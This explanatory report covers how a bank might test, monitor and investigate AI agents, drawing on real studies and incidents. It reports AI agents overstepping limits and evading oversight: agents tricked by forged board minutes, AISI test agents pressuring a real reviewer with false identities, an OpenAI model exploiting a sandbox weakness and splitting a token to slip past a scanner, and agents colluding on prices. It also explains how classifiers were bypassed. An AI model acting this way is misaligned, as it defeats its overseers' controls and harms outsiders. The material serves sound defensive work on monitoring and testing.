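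After a week the Journal switched to the newer model with the chief executive agent, Seymour Cash. For a while Claudius refused discounts and special requests. Then a reporter produced a forged company document and the minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to these, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which eventually accepted it, and everything became free again.

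Gardhouse and colleagues attribute the $1,000 loss to the upgraded system, but according to the Journal, it happened before the upgrade. The difference matters if the figure is used to measure progress. The upgraded agents also failed, but the Journal doesn't give a separate loss for them.

The participants in both offices knew they were in an experiment and enjoyed breaking it. Anthropic also told the Journal that the model had fewer safeguards than the one it offers the public. So the trials show what determined people could achieve, but give very little evidence of how often an ordinary customer would try. Determined people are still a large part of the bank's problem, because a forger could easily send 140 messages over a month.

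The bank could recruit 30 people and ask half of them to apply honestly, using anonymised copies of their own untidy paperwork. The other half would try to open accounts they shouldn't have, and the bank would pay them for each success. The bank should let them share tricks, since forgers do. An early test could be a letter on the bank's letterhead saying that the head of compliance has waived proof of address. If the agent accepts it, the bank learns that the agent treats a document as an instruction from whoever appears to have signed it.

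### Testing the person who checks the agent

Some deployers expect a human reviewer to catch the agent's mistakes. Testing the agent alone can't show whether the reviewer does.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents at work, 12 of them every day. They found that oversight begins well before the agent produces anything. Developers restrict what the agent may do, plan the task with it, watch it work and review the result. They also take shortcuts. For example, they find agent-written code hard to review, so some treat a passed test as a guarantee that the code is correct. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

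Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Participants described their own habits and weren't observed, so the study doesn't show how many errors they missed by taking shortcuts. The researchers chose experienced users at well-resourced companies and expect other people to have more trouble. A compliance officer with 40 files to clear before lunch is under similar pressure. If a green tick beside "sanctions list searched" usually means that a file is in order, she may stop opening the passport scan.

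The bank can measure this by slipping known mistakes into her queue. Suppose the agent only prepares files and the officer approves them. Every month the bank adds 20 forged passports that the agent has wrongly passed in earlier tests. In January she catches 18 of them, and in April she catches 9. If the agent misses 5% of forgeries, the share that gets past both of them has risen from

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%

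to

0.05 × 0.55 = 2.75%

The agent's own score hasn't changed. The test needs to use forgeries that the agent missed, because a scan good enough to fool the agent may also be harder for a person to spot. If the bank used crude forgeries, she would look like a better safeguard than she is.

The bank should tell its officers that some files are tests, and it must stop each test file before an account is opened. The officers will probably be more careful once they know, which inflates the test results but doesn't harm the bank.

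### What goes wrong between agents

Adding a supervisor agent is an obvious remedy for an agent that people can talk into things, and Anthropic tried it with one called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. But Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which also cost the shop revenue. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A tester who counted only discounts would have called the supervisor a success, but Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Seymour's supervision.

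The two agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Suppose each of two agents accepts a forged board document 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the document 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both accept it 10% of the time, and the second agent adds no protection. The bank can measure how much their mistakes overlap by giving both agents the same 200 forged documents separately and counting how many fool both.

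Agents can also fail to coordinate when nobody is trying to trick them. Claudius and Seymour sometimes chatted all night, drifting from business into exchanges about "eternal transcendence". A test that ended after ten messages would have missed this drift. In its tests, the bank should let its agents talk for as long as they could in live use, and count the messages they need to finish a task.

Agents can miscoordinate without communicating. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share a renewable resource, such as fish in a lake. Given neutral instructions, the models used up the resource quickly in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available. The simulations don't show how often this would happen in a company, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce. Suppose the bank's 20 copies of its agent share an allowance of 300 identity checks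 a day and handle 200 applicants between them. Each copy checks every passport twice, because a second check slightly improves accuracy. The allowance runs out after 150 applicants, and the other 50 have to wait. A test of one copy with 10 applicants and 20 checks would not reveal the shortage.

Claudius passed the forged board minutes on to Seymour, which started a small cascade. Reid and colleagues also cite a count of 506 attempts within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed.

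To test for cascades, the bank can plant a harmless instruction and see how far it travels. For example, a made-up payslip could tell the agent to put the word "heron" in its messages and ask other agents to do the same. If each agent that picks up the instruction passes it on to R others on average, and R is below 1, the expected number of affected agents is

1 + R + R² + ... = 1/(1 − R)

When R is 0.5, the instruction reaches 2 agents on average, including the first. When R is 0.9, it reaches 10. If R is above 1, the instruction can spread through most of the network. The bank can therefore learn a lot by measuring whether a new filter on incoming documents lowers R, even if some agents still pick up the instruction.

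Collusion is harder to test for because the companies whose agents collude may profit from it. Suppose the bank needs 200 credit checks a day and buys them from whichever of two bureaus is cheaper, or half from each if their prices are equal. Each check costs a bureau $1. Both charge $2, so each makes a profit of $100 a day. If one cuts its price to $1.90, it sells all 200 checks and makes $180 a day until the other matches the cut, after which each makes $90.

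The bureau that cuts its price gains $80 a day until the other responds, then loses $10 a day. If people set the prices and take five working days to respond, it gains $400 and takes 40 working days to lose it. If agents set the prices and respond within an hour, it gains $10, assuming an eight-hour day, and loses it by the end of the next day. Each agent can learn from experience that price cuts lose money, and prices stay at $2 without the agents exchanging any messages.

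There is evidence that this happens outside simulations. Reid and colleagues report that in the study of German petrol stations cited by Gardhouse and colleagues, margins rose by about 36% where two or three stations competed. The stations' pricing programs weren't language models and had no way to communicate with each other. Researchers have since seen agents built on language models raise prices together in simulations. Others have found that GPT-4o agents playing repeated games can develop the kind of signals they would need to coordinate covertly.

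Reading the agents' messages would catch only open agreements, so a tester also has to look at prices. The tester can run the same agents twice, once where they can see each other's prices and once where they can't. If prices are higher in the first run, the tester has a reason to look more closely. The bank can't run this test on the bureaus' agents by itself, and neither bureau has much reason to run it.

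### A joint test with the credit bureau

Reid and colleagues call this problem the "joint evaluation gap". When agents belong to different organisations, no organisation can test the whole system alone, because each can look inside only its own part. Reid and colleagues propose a shared testing environment, a sandbox where the participants' agents run together under conditions close to live use. The sandbox records what happens, and the participants share the results. The agreement that binds the organisations would also require them all to take part.

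Their proposal is brief, and they say methods for entering agents from independent organisations are still being developed. A test between the bank's agent A and the bureau's agent K might be set up like this.

| | Bank | Credit bureau | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings | Agent A with its live instructions, tools and memory | Agent K with its live instructions, tools and pricing | 200 made-up applicants, their credit files and a simulated identity service |
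| Records | Everything agent A does | Everything agent K does | Each message between the agents, and the final state of both test databases |
| Sees afterwards | Its own trace, the messages and details of agent A's errors | Its own trace, the messages and details of agent K's errors | Messages and results, plus the part of a private trace needed to explain a failure |

Of the 200 applicants, 40 have no credit history, 20 have scores within 10 points of the bank's limit, and 140 are straightforward. Each company first tests its agent alone. Agent A, working with the bank's simulated bureau, handles 196 applicants correctly and makes mistakes on 4 straightforward ones. Agent K returns the right answer for all 200, judged by the bureau's format. Someone combining these results would expect about 196 correct decisions.

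Together, the agents get 145 right. Agent A wrongly flags 36 of the 40 applicants without a credit history, because agent K reports a missing history as a zero. It also wrongly flags 15 of the 20 borderline applicants, whose scores were just high enough until repeated checks lowered them. It made the other 4 mistakes when tested alone, too. The companies agree on a code for "no history" and a limit of one search per application, then run the test again with some new applicants.

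In the next rounds, the host can make the test harder by slowing down agent K's replies, changing a field without warning, and adding an agent that passes on the "heron" instruction. It can also run all 20 copies of agent A over several simulated weeks, so that shared allowances run out and stored notes build up.

Agent K has to keep its real goals during the test. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion, deceptive bargaining and the overuse of shared resources between companies arise only when the parties have different goals. If the bureau charges for each search, it earns nine fees from nine searches of the same file and has little reason to object. A cooperative stand-in that warned agent A about repeated searches would hide this incentive.

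The bureau might also enter a better-behaved version of agent K in the test than the one it sells. The host can reduce this risk by recording which version it tested and comparing that version's replies with those the bank receives in live use. If the test version always explains a missing history but the live version sends a zero, the host tested a different agent from the one the bank uses.

A joint test result is out of date once either company changes its agent. Ten companies make 45 possible pairs, and an update by one company affects 9 of them. If each affected pair had to negotiate a new test every time, most would probably stop testing. This is a good argument for a permanent test environment where a company can enter its new version and rerun the old cases, whoever hosts and pays for it.

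Even a permanent environment covers only the agents that enter it, so it can't include the thousands of unknown agents that applicants might use to fill in forms. For those, the bank still needs simulated agents, including some that lie.

### Keeping trade secrets in a joint test

The bank won't want the bureau to learn how it detects fraud, and the bureau won't want to reveal how it calculates scores. They can keep most of this information private, because each agent can run on its owner's computers and connect to the environment through the messages it would send anyway. Neither company has to hand over its model or instructions, and the test uses made-up applicants. For cases where a company has to prove something about its agent or data, Reid and colleagues suggest cryptographic methods that confirm a claim without revealing the underlying details, such as proving that an account has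 sufficient funds without showing the balance.

However, results can also reveal secrets. In live use the bureau never sees whether agent A flags an applicant, but suppose it could see these decisions and choose the applicants' scores. It could start with a score of 500, then try 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Credit scores from 0 to 999 allow 1,000 possible limits, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so ten applicants would be enough to find the bank's limit exactly.

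That is why the host in this example writes the credit files, and why each company sees the details of only its own agent's errors. The bank can also use a different limit during the test, since the loop of repeated searches would appear whether the limit was 600 or 640. But changing the fraud rules as well would make the test less realistic, so the bank has to decide which secrets are more important to protect than the test's realism.

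Even with these measures, the messages might reveal something about either company's methods, and the host becomes an attractive target for thieves. But a company with a careless agent has the most to gain from refusing on grounds of secrecy, so a voluntary scheme may attract mainly the companies that need it least. The bank can make joint testing a condition of its contract with the bureau. A small lender probably can't, which is a reason to put the requirement in rules that everyone accepts before joining.

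### Limited trials with real applicants

The bank eventually has to test the agent on people who aren't acting. It can start in shadow mode, where the agent processes real applications but staff make the decisions without seeing its answers. Nobody gets a worse decision because of the agent, and the bank can compare the two sets of decisions. But because applicants never deal with the agent, shadow mode can't show how they would react to it, such as honest people starting to write "consultant" instead of "self-employed".

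In a limited trial, the agent's decisions take effect, but only for a small share of applicants and under tight controls. The bank might give the agent 5% of applications, tell those applicants about it, have an officer confirm every refusal, and cap what a new account can spend in its first month. Anthropic used a similar control in its shop. Claudius could research suppliers but could not pay for stock itself, so each purchase had to go through a person.

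Good results from a small trial can be weak evidence that an agent works well. At 50 applications a week, the bank needs six weeks to reach 300. If 1 applicant in 100 is a forger, those 300 include about 3 forgeries, and catching all of them is almost no evidence that the agent catches 95%. The officers may also be unusually attentive because the trial is new, and forgers may not have noticed the agent yet. The trial is better at finding common problems, such as confusing questions, or documents that nobody thought to include in the tests. To find rare failures, the bank has to rely more on its made-up forgeries and paid testers.

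### When a test reaches people who never agreed to it

Anthropic's staff and the journalists chose to take part, but in July 2026 a test reached people who had not agreed to. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of seven models in which agents had to solve a security challenge on simulated computer networks. AISI had given the agents access to the live internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

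In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the volunteer reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

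Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) went out of bounds, compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts for others to use, and agents in later runs found and used them. The percentages are therefore not reliable failure rates for the two models, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

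AISI's evidence is mixed on whether the agents understood that they were acting outside a fictional exercise, but the effect on the reviewer was the same either way. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called the main sequence the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

The agents reached the internet through access AISI had left open, not by breaking out of their sandbox. In some runs, AISI had also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed within the rules. That error explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI says it had once judged open access an acceptable risk and didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough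 as models improved.

The bank's tests could affect strangers in more ordinary ways. A tester invents an applicant called Maria Lopez, born on 3 April 1990, and gives her a payslip from a real hospital. The agent emails the hospital to confirm her job, then asks the live bureau for her credit history. The bureau finds a real Maria Lopez with the same date of birth and takes 2 points off her score, and she will probably never find out why.

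Testers therefore have a duty to protect people who haven't agreed to take part, and the protection shouldn't depend on the agent behaving well. The safest approach is to block all outside connections except those the test needs. In the first phase of its shop, Anthropic gave Claudius an email tool that couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. The bank can likewise route every message to a simulated hospital and use names and document numbers that it has confirmed belong to no one.

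A closed test may underestimate what an agent can do, so AISI allows specific connections and blocks the rest, which lets the agent download the tools it needs. AISI now also requires testers to justify internet access each time and plans to watch such runs as they happen. It is also adding checks that a task can be solved in the intended way. A tester can check this by having a person or a simple script solve the task first.

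The bank should also delete anything left over from one run before starting the next, and tell the agent plainly whom it may contact. That instruction is worth including, but the blocked connection is what protects Maria Lopez. If a message gets out anyway, the bank needs to know whom to notify and who will undo the damage. Here, it would write to the hospital and ask the bureau to remove the search from her file.

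## Watching live runs and deciding when to step in

A sealed-off test protects Maria Lopez because the bank decides in advance what the agent can reach. In live use the agent has to reach the real credit bureau and real applicants, so the bank needs to notice a bad run while it can still do something about it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automated systems that follow an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either stop the agent or hand the case to a person. (Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups.)

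Suppose the bank now also uses the agent for address changes, lost cards and other routine requests, and the agent completes 10,000 runs a day. If each trace takes ten minutes to read, more than 200 people would have to work full days to read them all. Software therefore has to choose which runs people see.

### From the trace to a decision

The first stage is a set of fixed rules for things that software can check with certainty, such as whether the agent searched the sanctions list before it approved an application, or whether it has opened more than 30 accounts in an hour. A rule takes almost no computation and can block an action before it happens. But rules can't detect that a payslip looks wrong, and an agent that searches the sanctions list for an applicant's nickname still passes a rule that only requires a search.

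Next, a classifier that uses little compute scores every run. It is usually a small model trained on examples of good and bad runs. It is useful for failures with too many variants to list in a rule, such as instructions hidden in an uploaded document. It often flags harmless runs and may miss kinds of failure that were not in its training examples.

A larger language model then reads the full traces of the suspicious runs, along with the bank's policy. This costs more, but it suits failures that depend on context. For example, the larger model can compare the stored note about a student's proof of address with the current application and detect that the applicant isn't a student.

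An officer judges the remaining cases. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a flagged compliance decision that might be defensible or discriminatory, and telling which it is requires knowledge of the field. The officer can also phone the applicant. She then lets the run continue, pauses it, reverses what the agent did, or restricts what it may do from then on.

Engineers call such a sequence of checks, each needing more resources than the last, a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a first layer used little computation to reject most of the images' contents and left only the ambiguous parts for closer analysis. But a run cleared by the classifier never reaches the later stages, so if the classifier misses a forged passport, neither the larger model nor the officer can catch it.

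The bank also still has to count flags by group, since these stages mostly examine one run at a time.

### How many alarms people can review

Suppose 1 in 2,000 of the bank's runs contains a serious failure, which is about 5 runs a day. The bank's monitor catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 4 | 1 | 5 |
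| Other runs | 100 | 9,895 | 9,995 |
| All runs | 104 | 9,896 | 10,000 |

Only 4 of the 104 alarms are real. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each takes about 17 hours a day. One officer working eight hours can review 48, which leaves 56 unreviewed each day and 280 after a five-day week. If she tries to finish them all each day, she has less than five minutes for each. She could mark every alarm harmless without reading it and be right 96% of the time.

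False alarms take up nearly all of this time. If the bank improves the monitor to catch every failure, the officers find one more failure a day and still have 105 alarms to review. If the bank instead cuts the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, they have 14 alarms to review, which takes a little over two hours.

People who watch company networks for intruders already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of them experience burnout, that many of their alerts are false, and that they routinely miss critical ones.

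Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs software, provides more direct evidence. By default it asks the user to approve commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later compared human testers with an automatic classifier. According to Hyrax, the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

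Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, and a quick approval prompt is different from a ten-minute review. Hyrax also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Users may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them. The bank will probably get better judgements if it gives its officers a few well-documented cases instead of a long series of yes-or-no prompts.

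The larger language model can shorten the queue. Suppose it reads the 104 flagged traces, keeps 90% of the real failures and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. About 14 traces then reach the officers, but the share of failures caught falls from 80% to 72%.

Claude Code's classifier also accepts more missed actions in exchange for fewer false alarms. According to gu-log's (2026) summary of Anthropic's results, adding a second stage cut the share of 10,000 real tool calls that were wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The trade is easy to defend for a coding tool that would otherwise interrupt its user on about one in twelve tool calls. A bank might accept it for address changes but send every alarm about a forged passport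 to an officer, whatever the larger model concludes.

### Random samples and scrutiny set by risk

The bank could save money by running the monitor on a random 5% of runs. It would get about 5 alarms a day, which one officer could review in under an hour. Each run has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, and the monitor catches 80% of failures, so the chance that any one monitored run produces a real alarm is 0.0004. The chance of catching at least one failure in a day is

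1 − (1 − 0.0004)^500 ≈ 18%

with the 5% sample, and

1 − (1 − 0.0004)^10,000 ≈ 98%

if the monitor checks every run. The 98% is the share of days with at least one catch. Even then, the monitor misses one failure in five.

Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network engineers learned to sample, for example by logging 1 packet of data in 1,000. At the bank, that rate would leave 10 runs a day to check, and those would include a serious failure about once every 200 days. Srikumar and Nguyen therefore combine sampling with tiers, in which riskier deployments get more monitoring.

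Partnership on AI proposes three criteria for deciding which agents need the most monitoring. The first is the stakes, or how serious a failure could be. The stakes are high for an agent that handles sensitive financial data and low for one that schedules meetings. The second is reversibility. Payments, deleted records and sent messages are hard to take back. Actions taken through another company's software may be reversible under some conditions. For example, a bank can have a mistaken credit search removed if the credit bureau cooperates. The third is the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in subtler ways than one that follows a fixed procedure.

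Partnership on AI offers these as illustrations and doesn't say how to weigh one against another. A thief who changes a customer's address can have the next bank card sent to himself, even though an address change may look low-stakes and easy to reverse. Anthropic combined stakes and reversibility in a single scale from 0 to 10 when it had a model re-grade flagged Claude Code sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company scored 10. The bank could rank its alarms on such a scale, so that an officer who runs out of time has at least seen the worst ones.

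Suppose the bank picks out the 1,000 riskiest runs each day, such as those that open an account or change an address just before a new card goes out. These runs contain 4 of the 5 failures. The bank monitors all 1,000 and a random 5% of the rest.

| What the bank monitors | Alarms a day | Hours of review | Failures caught, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 104 | 17 | 4.0 |
| A random 5% | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
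| The 1,000 riskiest and 5% of the rest | 18 | 3 | 3.2 |

The third option finds most of the failures in less than a fifth of the review time if the bank is right about which runs are riskiest. If only 1 of the 5 failures is among the runs the bank ranks riskiest, the bank catches about one a day. Reviewing the random 5% of the other runs can reveal this mistake, because over two months it should turn up about 2 failures if the ranking is right and about 10 if it is wrong.

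### What it costs to check every run

If the automatic checks use little enough computing power, the bank can run them on everything and ration only its officers' time. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an encouraging case, in which Anthropic cut the extra computing power its constitutional classifiers need from 23% to about 1%. These classifiers look for attempts to get a chatbot's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model.

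Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how the cost fell. Call the cost of checking every exchange with their larger classifier 1. They first added a smaller classifier, about a third as expensive, which screened everything and passed on about 10%. The cost became

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The smaller classifier made up 77% of this, so improving the larger one would have saved little. They then replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the chatbot's own model already produces while it writes. A probe costs almost nothing to run. It passed on 5.5% of the traffic, and the cost became

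0 + 0.055 × 1 ≈ 0.06

or about an eighth of the previous design.

The paper reports that the final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4.0 would add 1% to compute. The figures are compatible, since 3.5% of the previous generation's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%, but the 1% is an estimate for one model.

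Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of them. They also had people attack it for about 1,700 hours. In 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, but no single trick that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The trial doesn't show how many dangerous conversations the system missed, because nobody had checked the unflagged ones. The tests also covered only weapons questions, so they don't show how often such a system would notice that an agent had approved a forged passport, or what it would cost to run for that purpose.

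The bank can't simply copy the design either, because a probe needs access to the model's internals. If the bank rents its model, it would have to ask the developer to run one. An agent's trace may also be much longer than a chatbot conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company monitors all tool use by customers' copies of its GPT-6 Astra model at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

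The bank should therefore measure the cost of checking on its own traces. If reading a trace with the larger model costs as much as producing it with the agent, checking every run doubles the bill, while checking only the most suspicious 5% of runs raises it by 5%.

### Watching a whole sequence of actions

A monitor that judges one action at a time will miss problems that only appear across several actions. Suppose an applicant uploads a forged passport and the identity service rejects it. The agent handling the application crops the image, brightens it and sharpens it, resubmitting it until the service accepts it on the fifth attempt. The agent is allowed to make each of these calls, and none looks alarming alone, but together they amount to retrying a forgery until it passes.

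OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives two real examples from a model that could work for long periods. In the first, OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. The public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results on the website GitHub, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could follow those instead. In the second, a scanner detected a login token, a piece of text that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token in two and put it back together while its program was running, so that the scanner never read it whole.

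OpenAI stopped using the model internally and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions as it grows. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the model may continue. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so the replay supports the approach but doesn't show how often it works. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been adjusting it to interrupt people less.

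Chatbot monitors have a similar weakness. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past a system that checked questions and answers separately, for example by telling the chatbot to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Attackers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against a classifier that checked both together, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the earlier system. That is about half the rate, though both counts are small.

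The Australian Government requires its agencies to monitor agents continuously. In an addendum to its AI technical standard, it suggests watching sequences of actions, the agent's memory, and changes in what the agent is allowed to do. The bank can start with the sequences it already knows. A fixed rule limiting each applicant to two identity checks would have stopped the retries at no extra cost. The larger model can look for sequences nobody has described yet.

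The monitor can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. Suppose the bank's agent writes that the face doesn't match the passport well, but that the applicant has already complained twice, and then approves the application. Its tool calls look routine, and only the reasoning shows what went wrong. Reasoning without such remarks doesn't prove that a run was sound, because a model can leave out what influenced it. An update can also make this monitoring less useful. OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

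### Choosing between a pause, a reversal and a restriction

An alarm doesn't have to be certain to justify a pause. Suppose an account opened for a forger costs the bank $2,000 on average, and holding an application until an officer has looked at it costs $5. About 3.8% of the first monitor's alarms are real, so pausing saves

0.038 × $2,000 ≈ $77

per alarm, far more than the $5 it costs. Refusing the applicant automatically would save the same $77, but in 96% of cases the bank would be turning away an honest customer. If such a customer is worth $300, refusal costs about $288 per alarm. The same alarm therefore justifies a pause but not a refusal. This sum leaves out the harm to the honest applicant, who may need the account to receive wages on Friday, so the bank should also limit how long a pause can last.

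A pause helps only if it comes in time. OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief Australia reports that this monitor checks actions after they happen, although a faster version might eventually check them beforehand. The bank can take a minute to run a check before the agent opens an account, since the applicant can wait. The bank also needs to decide what happens when the monitor breaks down. Address lookups can probably continue, but new accounts should wait.

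The bank should choose the points at which a run may stop. If it stops the agent after the account is open but before the spending limit is set, the account stays open without a limit.

When the agent has already acted, the officer has to reverse what she can. She can close the account and correct the file, but she can't recover money that has left the bank, and she may have to tell people outside the bank what happened. She can act faster if the bank already has a written list of the agent's possible actions, how to undo each one, and who can do it. The bank should try the steps on a test account beforehand, because a procedure nobody has used may not work.

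A restriction affects future runs. If an officer confirms one forged passport, the bank might close that account and check other recent applications with similar documents. If she confirms five in a day, the agent may have changed, and the bank can take away its tool for opening accounts. The agent then goes back to preparing files for officers until the bank has repeated the tests. This is usually better than switching the agent off, because it is still needed to replace lost cards.

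A milder option than stopping the run is to steer the agent, which *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) distinguishes from monitoring it in real time and from auditing it afterwards. For example, an officer who sees the agent ask a student for the wrong document could correct the instruction and let the run continue.

The officers need to know what they are allowed to do for all of this to work. The Australian Government's *Statement 38* requires agencies to make sure operators understand when, why and how to intervene, and to assess whether human oversight works. If an officer has to find a manager before she can pause anything, the bank should include that delay when it measures its response time.

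### Checking the monitor itself

The bank has assumed that its monitor catches 80% of failures, and it needs evidence for that number. It can collect past runs, have people label the failures, and check how many of them the monitor flags. If the monitor catches 40 of 50 labelled failures, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 67% to 89%. At 67%, the bank would miss about 12 failures a week instead of 7.

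Like tests built from real traces, past cases are biased towards failures that somebody noticed. OpenAI's check of its internal monitor has the same limit. IT Brief Australia reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of runs over five months and raised about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity, many caused by OpenAI's own deliberate tests. It flagged every incident that employees had reported separately. This is good evidence about incidents that employees notice, but weak evidence about incidents that both they and the monitor missed.

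Reading unflagged runs at random would remove the bias, but it is slow. The monitor leaves 9,896 runs unflagged each day, and about 1 of them is a serious failure. An officer who reads 100 of them a day will find a serious failure roughly every three months. The bank can learn faster by planting made-up failures in the live queue, as it does to test its compliance officer, and counting how many the monitor flags.

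The labels may be wrong, so the bank can have two officers judge the same 104 alarms separately. Suppose each finds 4 real failures, but only 2 of them are the same. The officers agree on 100 of the 104 alarms, or 96%, but disagree on 4 of the 6 that either of them called a real failure. The bank should report agreement on those 6 separately and have the officers discuss them until they can write a clearer standard.

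The officers should also make their judgements before they see the monitor's. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students looked for failures in a shopping chatbot, with and without AI assistants. One assistant, the Detector, flagged 275 of 310 exchanges, and the students chose the same category of failure as the Detector for 96% of those. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unedited. But they counted only 51 of the 310 attacks as successful, so choosing the same categories probably didn't mean they agreed that the chatbot had failed so often. Some of them complained that the Detector reported too much. If the bank measures its monitor against officers who have already read the monitor's verdict, the result may mostly show how willing they are to accept it.

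Park and colleagues also interviewed four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail. One said her team's job was no longer necessarily to attack AI systems but "to manage the red teaming agents" that do so. The practitioners wanted to know when a testing assistant's attack methods were last updated and whether they still matched current ones. One worried that AI-written attacks would "converge upon averages" and leave unusual failures untested. They also wanted to see which kinds of failure an audit had covered, and to repeat a successful attack after a fix. They disagreed about what to look at first. One started with the most severe failures and another with the most frequent, while a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. Four people from one industry can't show how common these views are. They were discussing assistants that run tests, but a bank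 could fairly ask the same questions about a monitor of live runs.

To assess coverage, the bank needs to know the share of runs the monitor scores and the number of labelled cases for each row of the risk register. If the agent completed 10,000 runs yesterday and the monitor scored 9,400, the other 600 went unchecked, and the bank should find out whether they have something in common. Labelled cases need to be counted by row because a monitor that catches 40 of 50 failures overall may have been tested on 48 forged passports and only 2 unjustified waivers of proof of address, too few to show how well it catches those waivers.

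The bank should store the monitor's version with every verdict, including its model, its instructions and the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose daily alarms fall from 104 to 50 in a week when the developer updates the agent and the bank updates the monitor. The bank can run the old monitor on the new traces. If the old monitor still raises about 104 alarms a day, the drop came from the monitor update, and the agent may be failing as often as before.

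## Reporting and investigating incidents across organisations

Suppose the bank's monitor flags a run. The agent was trying to confirm an applicant's salary, and one of the applicant's files contained a login for the company that runs his employer's payroll. The agent used the login, downloaded the payslips of 60 colleagues to find his, and correctly approved the application. An officer can restrict the agent, but the bank can't settle the matter alone, because neither the payroll company nor the 60 colleagues know that anyone has used the login.

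### What to do after a serious alarm

The bank has to stop the agent without destroying the evidence. It removes the agent's web access and copies the trace, the stored notes, the instructions and the version numbers before anyone restarts or repairs anything. It also suspends the automatic deletion of old logs. If the agent is still downloading payslips, the bank cuts the connection before copying anything.

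The bank then checks whether the other 19 copies of the agent have done the same thing, and whether the login has ended up in a stored note. Only the payroll company can cancel the login, so the bank needs to phone the payroll company's security team that morning, before anyone knows why the agent did it. The two companies also have to agree who will tell the 60 colleagues, or each may leave it to the other. The bank should lock away the downloaded payslips until the companies have agreed what to do with them, because deleting them at once would remove the proof of what the agent took.

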